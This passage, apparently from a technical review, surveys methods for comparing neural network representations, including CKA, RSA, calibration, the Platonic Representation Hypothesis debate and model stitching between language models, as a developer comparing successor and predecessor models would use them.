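Calibration assumes that, if the models were unrelated, any pairing of the texts would be equally likely. A test set with ten paraphrases of each of 100 sentences breaks this assumption, so the shuffles must respect the groups. The null hypothesis that the models are unrelated is also very weak, since it is almost certainly false for two competent language models reading the same English texts. The developer with the successor model would learn more by shuffling only among texts on the same topic, because the score would then have to exceed what agreement about topics alone produces.

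### Outliers and shifted groups

Even a score far above chance may depend on very few inputs. If two models each represent 100 texts with a single number, −1 for the same 50 texts and +1 for the other 50, their CKA is 1. Moving one text in the second model from +1 to +100 lowers CKA, which in one dimension is the squared correlation, to 0.04. A later layer whose output depends only on whether the number is positive would still give the same output for every text.

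An outlier can also raise the score. If both models placed the same malformed text extremely far from the others, CKA would be close to 1 no matter how they arranged the remaining 99.

Moving a whole group of inputs can also lower the score. In the earlier example of four sentences at the corners of a square, shifting both sport sentences 18 units further along the topic axis has the same effect as stretching that axis tenfold. CKA drops to 0.71, even though the sport and law sentences are still on opposite sides of zero. Debiasing doesn't solve this, because with many sentences at each corner, the debiased score would also be about 0.71. Davari and colleagues studied such shifts in real networks and, according to Murphy and colleagues, found that a targeted attack can change CKA arbitrarily without changing the network's behaviour.

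Indices based on the order of distances are harder to manipulate. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing random triplets of inputs and measuring the share for which both models agree on whether the second or third input is closer to the first. Ignoring ties, unrelated representations score ½ on average, regardless of width or the number of inputs. Corrupting 10 inputs out of 1,000 can change the index by at most about 0.03, because only about 3% of triplets include a corrupted input. Like other order-based indices, this one doesn't reflect how large any distance is.

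### Tests with known answers

When two similarity indices disagree, it is hard to tell which is right, because there is no independent measurement of how similar two networks are. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six tests built around cases where the answer is at least partly known. It covers 24 indices, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs.

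In two of the tests, the known answer comes from the models' predictions. If two models differ more in accuracy, or in their individual outputs, an index should give them a lower similarity. The other four tests rely on how the networks were built. In one, a good index should find nearby layers more similar than distant ones. In the other three, the researchers train groups of models that differ in one controlled way:

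- Some groups learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or wholly random.
- Some groups learn from data with a planted clue that gives away the label, while for other groups the clue is unreliable.
- Some groups learn from data with more artificial variation than others.

An index passes if it rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups.

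The planted clue comes closest to a test of mechanism, since one model may use the clue to reach a label that another reaches from the rest of the text. The language part is also fairly close to the successor case, because all the groups for ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 start from the same pretrained model, so an index has to detect what fine-tuning changed. But these are classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and an index that passes may still miss a difference in manner or values. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the tests based on predictions, which is that two models with the same representations may give different answers because their final classifiers differ.

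In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead asked how well an index separates families of models. They compared 35 image-recognition models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether training used labels. They tested RSA, Procrustes and two other indices, but not CKA. The other two were linear predictivity, which allows any linear map from one model to the other, and soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but may split a neuron's match among several.

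| Index | Separation ($d'$) | Clustering (silhouette) | Correct ordering (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Here $d'$ is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The silhouette is near 1 when every model is much closer to its own family than to others, and near 0 when models lie on the border between families. The AUC is the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families, so 0.5 is chance level.

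Among the three indices that fit a map, the more freedom the map had, the worse the index separated the families. This gives some support to Kornblith and colleagues' view that an index that ignores every invertible linear map ignores too much. However, the test assumes that models from the same family should cluster, and Wu and colleagues point out that models from different families may have converged. An index can also score well on the test by picking up architecture, which is of little use to the developer, whose two models may well share an architecture and differ in character.

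### Geometry without the same computation

If the score is still high after we have dealt with chance, layer selection and outliers, do the two models compute the same thing?

The answer seems to be yes, according to a theorem by Almudévar and Ortega. It is a more practical version of their ideal-reader result described earlier, and it allows only certain maps, such as linear ones. If allowed maps convert each representation exactly into the other, then both representations support the same answers on every task whose answer the input determines. This is because a reader built for one representation also works on the other if a map converts the activations first. The theorem assumes that chaining two allowed maps gives another allowed map, and that the same input always produces the same activation.

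One study of 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers measured how much of each representation's variance a map from the other could reproduce. As that share approached 1, it became almost certain that the early layers of one network, joined to the late layers of the other, would keep more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept their accuracy, so a low score did not mean the joined network would lose accuracy. The study included no transformers and no pairs that matched a convolutional network with a fully connected one. CKA only approximated the study's measure, though it did so well in fully connected networks, where it accounted for about 94% of the variation.

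*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes how loosely geometry and function can be connected in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve completely. The network's output is $W_2W_1x$ and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map applied to the hidden representation, as in the argument for CCA, so the geometry can change while the output stays the same. If the task ignores some differences among the inputs, the geometry can vary even more, because the hidden layer can represent those differences in almost any way.

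CKA does not reliably indicate whether two models do the same job. If both models represent the four sentences as the same square in their hidden layers, but one outputs the topic and the other outputs the language, their CKA is 1 even though they do different jobs. If both output the topic, but one stretches the language axis tenfold, their CKA is 0.71 even though they do the same job.

Real networks don't seem to arrange their hidden layers at random, so Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would tie geometry to the task. Good performance on new data doesn't do it, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. An error in $W_2$ gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in $W_1$ gets multiplied by $W_2$, so the most robust network keeps both small. The expected damage grows with

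$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs to the network. Minimising this sum fixes the hidden geometry up to a rotation or reflection. If two networks learned the same task under this pressure, RSA would find them identical. Training methods that favour small weights push in a similar direction, though minimising the size of the weights alone can lead to a different geometry for the same task.

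They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this network, so it shows only what is possible. But it means that a low similarity score between two models isn't evidence that they behave differently.

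Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, show the opposite problem, again with digits. They trained small image networks either normally or with an extra penalty that pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit, using 20 random starting points for each. Comparisons with the normal networks gave almost the same scores whether the other network was normal or specialised:

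| Measure | Normal | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The measure in the last row treats each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of neurons. The specialised networks also used more separate sets of neurons for different digits, and in one layer, neurons that preferred the same digit were much more strongly connected to each other.

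We would expect roughly this from the indices' invariances. Rotating a representation can turn specialised neurons into neurons that each respond to several digits, without changing any of the three indices. Bertram and colleagues note that the indices were never meant to establish that two networks share a circuit. The indices are still somewhat sensitive to specialisation, since CKA fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897 when the penalty was five times as strong.

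The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. Averaged over strongly blurred images, the normal networks were right 31.8% of the time and the specialised ones 28.2%. This difference was barely significant, and it was not significant at any single level of blur. The penalty changed both the neurons' responses and their connections, so we can't tell which caused the gap.

These networks don't contradict the theorem that representational similarity is enough for functional similarity, partly because the theorem requires an exact match and their CKA is only 0.976. Even when CKA is much higher, two models can differ in a way that matters. Suppose two models represent eight sentences that vary in language, topic and politeness. Both place language and topic at ±1, but only the second records politeness, at ±0.1 on a third axis. Their CKA is above 0.9999, yet one can recover politeness perfectly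 from the second model and not at all from the first.

The theorem is about what a reader could extract, so two networks could also satisfy it exactly and still have different circuits. It covers only the inputs on which the representations match. Bertram and colleagues computed their similarity scores on ordinary digits, so they couldn't have learned from even a perfect score how the networks would handle blurred ones.

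## Do representations converge as models grow?

If all capable models developed similar representations, a high similarity score between two of them would be unremarkable. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or in different modalities (such as text and images). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and sentences are like the shadows, and a model that learns from enough of either should recover a representation of the world that produced them.

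### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes, which could operate together:

- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied data and tasks narrows the options.
- A larger model can come closer to the best possible representation, if there is one, so large models should end up closer to each other.
- Neural networks tend to find simple ways of fitting their data, and this bias may get stronger as they grow.

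If representations converge as models grow, the bias towards simplicity must explain much of the convergence. Braun and colleagues showed that two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden geometry, so even perfect performance on every task wouldn't restrict a model to one representation. Some other factor has to determine which of the equally good representations a model learns.

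Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one image and one caption. They consider contrastive learners, which train by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the dot products of such a learner become

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If $a$ and $b$ each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would pair them 1% of the time. If they actually make up 4% of pairs, the logarithm is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Because every image has exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for images and captions. An image model and a text model therefore have the same dot products up to a constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances,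 so the two models agree on the distance between any two events.

Real captions don't capture everything in an image. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect vision and language models to align only as far as the shared information allows. The proof is also limited to contrastive learners, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token.

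### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They grouped the models by how many visual tasks each did well, then measured mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) within each group on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. More detailed captions also raised the overlap. Language models that aligned better with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

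But the highest overlap was only about 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. This is still well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance for the 1,024 image-caption pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and full overlap is noise or a sign of major differences.

### What calibration does to the trend

The trend could also come from the way the indices behave in larger models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models, again using 1,024 image-caption pairs and the best-matching layers. They then calibrated the scores against shuffled pairings and checked how strongly each index still tracked the capability of the language model:

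| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. A version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration. They infer that the same inputs are neighbours in different models, but that the distances between those neighbours differ.

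A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, so the paper's claim that the global trend "largely disappears" seems a little strong. The paper presents its hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

### More inputs, closer neighbours

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, but in such a small collection they may not be close enough to count as "local". *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) points out that two models can share a neighbour merely because the collection contains no better match. Given more candidates, a vision model may match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but mKNN counts them as a disagreement.

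To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With the original collection, the overlap was 0.135 for $k=10$ and 0.058 for $k=1$. With 15 million candidates, it fell to 0.008 and 0.001. Even 0.008 is far above the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection this large. But Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree whatever the size of the collection, so they interpret an overlap of about 1% as partial agreement rather than convergence.

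Using more inputs doesn't seem to cause the fall automatically. Pairs of models that both process text, or both process images, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when $k$ grew with the collection so that the neighbours were always the closest 1%. With a million candidates and $k=10$, better language models no longer aligned better with vision models, but the trend returned when the neighbours were the closest 1%. On this account, the neighbourhood trend that survived calibration is a trend in fairly coarse agreement.

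Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer models continued the original trend, testing 55 language models in the original setup with 1,024 pairs and $k=10$. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' alignment levelled off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted it worse than a simple average would have. On two benchmarks closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision model fixed, which could limit how far alignment rises, but the same levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

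### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

CKA and mKNN differ both in how much of the geometry they count and in whether the lengths of the distances matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances, and versions of both measures that take distances into account.

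Their global measure compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree joins all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links whose total length is as small as possible, and the measure is the share of links that appear in both trees. In the earlier example, the inputs are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other. Both trees join each input to the next, so the overlap is 1, even though the last link is 4 units long in one model and 90 in the other.

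To bring distances in, You and colleagues weight each shared link by

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. They weight shared neighbours in the same way. A smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

After calibration, neighbour overlap and tree overlap between vision and language models generally rose with capability. The trend flattened at both the local and global scales as You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances. They conclude that models converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

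The measure gets strict very quickly as $\tau$ shrinks. At $\tau=1$, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.91. At $\tau=0.01$, the middle of the three highlighted settings, it counts for less than 0.0001. The flat trend at the strict settings therefore shows that the distances are not nearly identical. Few people would have expected such a close match from models trained on different modalities.

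Tree overlap may also reflect mostly local structure. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision-language pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so tree overlap measures mostly the same thing as mKNN with $k=1$. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number rose with model size.

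### Is global convergence still possible?

Shi and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. From weakest to strongest, two models might agree on:

1. each input's nearest neighbours
2. the ranking of all other inputs by their distance from each input
3. the order of all distances
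4. all distances up to a common scale
5. all distances exactly

The models in Huh and colleagues' proof agree exactly on all distances, the strongest kind of agreement listed, but their experiments measured agreement on neighbours, the weakest kind. Using more inputs with a fixed $k$ also makes the neighbour test stricter, because each input's ten nearest neighbours are then closer to it. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in overlap to this. That seems close to Koepke and colleagues' view, since they took the collapse as evidence that the agreement is coarse.

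The disagreement about calibration is more serious. CKA's chance level varies from layer to layer with the effective number of dimensions. When researchers calibrate the maximum score over all pairs of layers, the threshold tends to be close to the highest chance level of any pair, even if the best real score came from a pair with a much lower chance level.

Suppose a small language model's best score with a vision model is 0.50, and the threshold is 0.10. A larger model's best score is 0.55, but one of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, so they fall with model size even though the raw scores rise. If the layers that scored 0.55 had a threshold of 0.10 when calibrated alone, their calibrated score would be 0.50, and the calibrated scores would also rise.

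In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of the individual models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend.

None of this shows global convergence, since a trend can keep its sign and still be weak. Gröger and colleagues also had a good reason to calibrate the maximum, because picking the best layers inflates the score. But the loss of the global trend is now poor evidence against global convergence. Choosing the layers before looking at the scores would avoid this inflation, and debiased CKA would avoid the uneven chance levels.

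### Agreement between language models

The disputed trends are mostly in how closely language models align with vision models. A developer comparing a successor with its predecessor is comparing two language models, whose representations are much more similar than those of a language model and a vision model.

Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They computed representational similarity analysis (RSA) separately within each class of image to test whether two models order the distances among similar pictures in the same way. Six language models from several families scored between 0.94 and 0.98 with each other. Vision models agreed less with language models. Over all the images, RSA between the two types was only 51% to 58% of the level among vision models, and making the descriptions longer than 100 to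 250 words barely raised it.

The agreement that Wu and Khosla found on web text was much lower, as described earlier: about 0.53 over all pairs of texts and 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, ranks all the distances in each model and correlates the ranks, giving each pair of texts a weight $W_{ij}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}.$$

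Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the ranks of the distance between texts $i$ and $j$ in the two models, minus each model's weighted average rank. With equal weights, this is ordinary RSA. Giving a weight of 1 to pairs that are near neighbours in either model, and 0 to the rest, restricts the comparison to neighbourhoods.

It is hard to say why the two studies got such different levels. Wu and Khosla included encoder-only models, which mostly learn to fill in or detect altered words rather than continue a text, and they used the second-to-last layer of every model. The texts also differed greatly, and a long description of a photograph contains more information that models can represent similarly than a sentence from the web does. The claim that language models have similar representations is too vague to be true or false without specifying the models, the texts and the scale.

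Wu and Khosla found stronger agreement globally than locally, while Gröger and colleagues found convergence only locally. Both findings can be true because the first concerns the level of agreement and the second concerns how agreement changes as models grow. For example, two small models might score 0.60 globally and 0.05 locally, while two large models score 0.60 globally and 0.15 locally. Global agreement is stronger in both pairs, but only local agreement has grown. Wu and Khosla note that they compared different scales within the same pairs of models and did not examine how agreement changes with model size, so their finding that language models agree broadly doesn't show that the models are converging.

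### What the agreement depends on

Wu and Khosla also introduced counterfactual RSA, which tests what a shared geometry responds to. It compares model A's distances between the original sentences with model B's distances from each original sentence to altered versions of the others:

$$\rho\Big(\big[d(a_i,a_j)\big]_{i\neq j},\ \big[d(b_i,b_j')\big]_{i\neq j}\Big),$$

where $b_j'$ is B's activation for the altered version of sentence $j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. If the alteration makes no difference to B's activations, the result is the same as ordinary RSA. A large drop means that the agreement depended on whatever the alteration changed.

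Changing a sentence's logical scope had by far the largest effect. Agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.18 across pairs such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and a sentence in which a person is riding it. Agreement hardly changed after swapping who advised whom in a sentence about a president and a doctor, changing the grammatical hierarchy, or reversing the order of two sentences. Wu and Khosla infer that agreement on these inputs depends largely on shared words.

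Scrambling the words of one model's sentences lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.22, whereas paraphrasing them lowered it only to 0.44, so destroying word order entirely does have an effect. The insensitivity to roles is more worrying for a comparison of character. An assistant should respond very differently to a user who threatened someone than to a user who was threatened, but a similarity score based on ordinary text may hardly depend on whether two models draw that distinction in the same way.

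Some of the agreement doesn't require meaningful language. Wu and Khosla gave both models lists of made-up words and got an RSA of 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with only one word replaced by a made-up one. It is hard to see how a shared model of reality could explain this agreement. Similar spelling, length or division into tokens seems more likely, though the experiment doesn't distinguish between the three.

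### Shared reality, shared data or shared training

Models may align because they converge on reality, but also because they learn from overlapping web text, usually by predicting the next token. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment.

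Shi and colleagues prove that the training objective can also matter, in a simple setting where two contrastive learners train on the same relation with different objectives. As the data grow, the two learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs in one learner, the other learner has

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

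where $t$ is a temperature setting. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.73. The second was four times the first and is now only 2.2 times as large. Every neighbour stays the same, but CKA remains below 1 however much data the learners get. Training both with the same objective removes the difference.

Even with the same objective, two training runs may produce different representations. In a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, many hidden geometries give equally good reconstructions. Shi and colleagues show that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting weights determine which geometry the network reaches. In this setting, more data doesn't bring two runs together, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does. These results may not carry over to large models, since several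 predictions failed in experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

There are philosophical objections too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share semantic structure but considers the Platonic explanation unmotivated. One of its objections is that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't itself a representation.

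Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar geometry doesn't establish what either model represents. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light. We can't determine from its correlation with dogs whether it represents dogs, sometimes incorrectly, or represents both dogs and badly lit horses. Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on how later parts of the system use the state, which an index of geometric similarity doesn't measure.

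### What convergence does to a high score

If capable models generally have similar representations, whatever the reason, the developer learns little about a particular pair from a high score. Suppose the successor and its predecessor score 0.96 on the descriptions of photographs. The six language models in Koepke and colleagues' comparison scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so a competitor's model might score as high with the predecessor. The score is evidence of a special relationship only if it is higher than the predecessor's scores with unrelated models of similar ability, on the same texts and at the same layers. A high score would be stronger evidence in the smallest neighbourhoods of web text, where Wu and Khosla found little agreement.

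## Interchangeable layers: model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations. It builds a hybrid by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other with a small trained map. A similarity index describes the two models' activations but doesn't show whether either model could use the other's.

### Building a hybrid

Let $A_{\le i}$ be model A's computation up to layer $i$, and let $B_{>j}$ be everything model B does after layer $j$, including the last step that produces probabilities. The map $T$ between them, called the stitch, is usually affine, which means that it multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. The hybrid is

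$$H(x)=B_{>j}\big(T(A_{\le i}(x))\big), \qquad T(h)=hP+b.$$

Researchers freeze both models and train only $P$ and $b$. For language models, they measure the hybrid's loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They compare this with the losses of A and B alone. If the hybrid's loss is 0.69 higher than B's, the hybrid typically gives the correct token half the probability that B does.

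Stitching ignores the same differences as CCA, but it also requires B's later layers to work with the translated activations as they are. Stitching A into B can give a different result from stitching B into A.

The method comes from image recognition. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another and called the result a "Franken-CNN", as Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues recount in *NinaXander* (2026). In 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together networks that differed in random starting weights, width or amount of training, and even stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them. The hybrids lost little accuracy, which seemed to support the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

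### Why the map has to be weak

A's early activations usually still identify the text, so if the stitch could be any function, it could recover the text, run a copy of B's early layers on it, and pass the resulting activations to B's later layers. The hybrid would then perform as well as B no matter what A had computed.

An affine map can't do this. Researchers also apply the same map at every position in a transformer, so it can't move information from one word to another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes affine maps as the general consensus.

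An affine map between two models of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters. If it is fitted to too few tokens, it could match almost anything, so researchers have to test the hybrid on text they didn't use for fitting. Kornblith and colleagues raised the same problem about CCA.

Two controls help show how much of a hybrid's performance comes from the stitch itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes inserting the same kind of stitch into each original model and training it on the same data. In its tests on image models, the hybrids generally did better than both self-stitched models, so the stitch's extra capacity couldn't explain their performance. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights, which gives something like a chance level, as shuffling the inputs does for a similarity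 index.

### Two ways to fit the map

In task-loss matching, researchers train the stitch to make the hybrid good at the task, such as predicting the next token. In direct matching, they ignore the task and make the translated activations as close as possible to B's own:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|T(A_{\le i}(x))-B_{\le j}(x)\big\|^2.$$

Direct matching and task-loss matching can give very different maps. Suppose A represents a text about sport as $+1$ and a text about law as $-1$, while B represents them as $+2$ and $-2$. B's later layers turn the number $z$ into a probability of sport, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Direct matching finds $T(a)=2a$, so the hybrid has the same loss as B, about 0.127. Task-loss matching keeps increasing the multiplier because each increase lowers the loss, which is about 0.00005 at $T(a)=10a$. The hybrid then has a lower loss than B, but only because B's later layers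 receive values that no text would produce in B.

Direct matching has its own weakness because it weights errors by size rather than by importance to the later layers. In the earlier example of eight sentences, a stitch into the model that records politeness faintly could lose politeness completely and still reproduce 99.5% of the variance. Conversely, an error in a direction that the later layers ignore counts against the match even though it does no harm.

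### Hybrids of language models

Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, stitched language models by task-loss matching. They joined OPT models of different sizes (1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters), Pythia models of different sizes (410 million to 2.8 billion), and one pair from different families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They plotted loss against the position of the cut and described the hybrids as slightly worse than the originals.

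The hybrids wrote fluent text, though one made of two Pythia models wrongly stated that functional MRI produces images of the heart. Embedding layers were extremely hard to stitch to anything else. Middle layers were much easier, and stitching even worked when the first 16 layers of Pythia-410M replaced the first two layers of Pythia-1.4B. Baek and colleagues infer that middle layers still carry information about individual tokens. The ease of stitching them could also mean that task-loss matching is too permissive.

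In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching instead. They trained maps in both directions at once, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't return the original. Both models in each pair came from the same family and used the same tokenizer. The table gives their losses on web text.

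| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small early, large late | Large early, small late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to the originals'. That seems fair for GPT-2 but generous for some of the others. When the early layers of the small Gemma feed the late layers of the large one, the loss is 0.92 higher than the large model's, so the hybrid typically gives the correct token about 40% of the probability the large model gives it. No hybrid had a lower loss than either of its originals.

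The Gemma pair also shows that a map between models can preserve information without making it usable. Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised the small model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.53, so almost all the information could be recovered by mapping back. The large model's late layers still couldn't use the translated activations well.

Zhang and Xin (2026) got a much worse result in a smaller experiment, reported in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's. The translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the real ones, but substituting them into the larger model cut the share of answers containing the correct phrase from 8.8% to 0.25%. The map was fitted to activations scaled to length 1, so its outputs were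 about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised the share to only 0.76%. Replacing the larger model's activations with its own, using the same code, changed nothing.

The task was almost too hard for the model even at baseline (8.8%), and the experiment covered only one pair at one depth. The cosine may also overstate how well the map works, because activations often share a large constant component that makes any two of them look alike. In Kotama and colleagues' own hybrids, removing this component lowered a correlation from 0.965 to 0.901.

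Kotama and colleagues joined two models with different architectures. Pythia is a transformer, and RWKV is a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of looking back over the text. Both had about 7 billion parameters. The map between them was a small nonlinear network trained to match activations, without using the task loss. A hybrid of Pythia's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered 62.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for RWKV alone, 65.3% for Pythia alone and about 25% for guessing. Hybrids cut near the middle scored 57.5% with Pythia's layers first and 48.6% with RWKV's layers first.

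The hybrids did much worse on text unlike the short instructions and responses that Kotama and colleagues had used to train the map. On other instructions and responses, the better hybrid had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 3.85, between those of the two original models. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 45.0, while the originals had 11.3 and 16.2. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text instead gave 21.7, so part of the increase came from the map rather than from a difference between the models. A stitch trained on ordinary prose might fail in the same way on conversations, where a developer would look for character.

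In the same pair of models, linear CKA between layers at the same depth averaged only 0.05. Yet affine maps from one model's activations explained about half the variance in the other's on held-out text. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Kotama and colleagues rescaled every coordinate before fitting the maps but not before computing CKA. Still, two models with low CKA can be similar enough to stitch.

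All of these pairs, except perhaps Mistral and Llama, shared something that made stitching easier. Pythia and RWKV had the same tokenizer, width, number of layers and pretraining corpus. Chen and colleagues didn't try pairs from different families or text in a chat format. None of these experiments stitched an assistant to its successor and checked whether the hybrid kept their character. Also, not every stitched model is evidence of similarity. *KLAS* (2026) joins the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and then fine-tunes the hybrids, so their performance may come as much from the fine-tuning as from any match between the originals.

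### Moving features, probes and steering vectors

A stitch can carry more than activations. If $v$ is a direction in model A, then $vP$ is the corresponding direction in model B. Chen and colleagues used this to move three kinds of object between models, which tests whether directions keep their meaning:

- A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them to activations from Pythia-160M, after mapping these down to the smaller model. Averaged over eight tasks, the accuracy was similar to that of probes trained on the larger model directly.
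- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language often worked in the other, but the results were split, with some languages transferring well and others hardly at all. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.
- A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, also transfers, because both of its ends are affine and can absorb the stitch. The transferred version was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. As a starting point for further training, though, it saved 30% to 50% of the computation.

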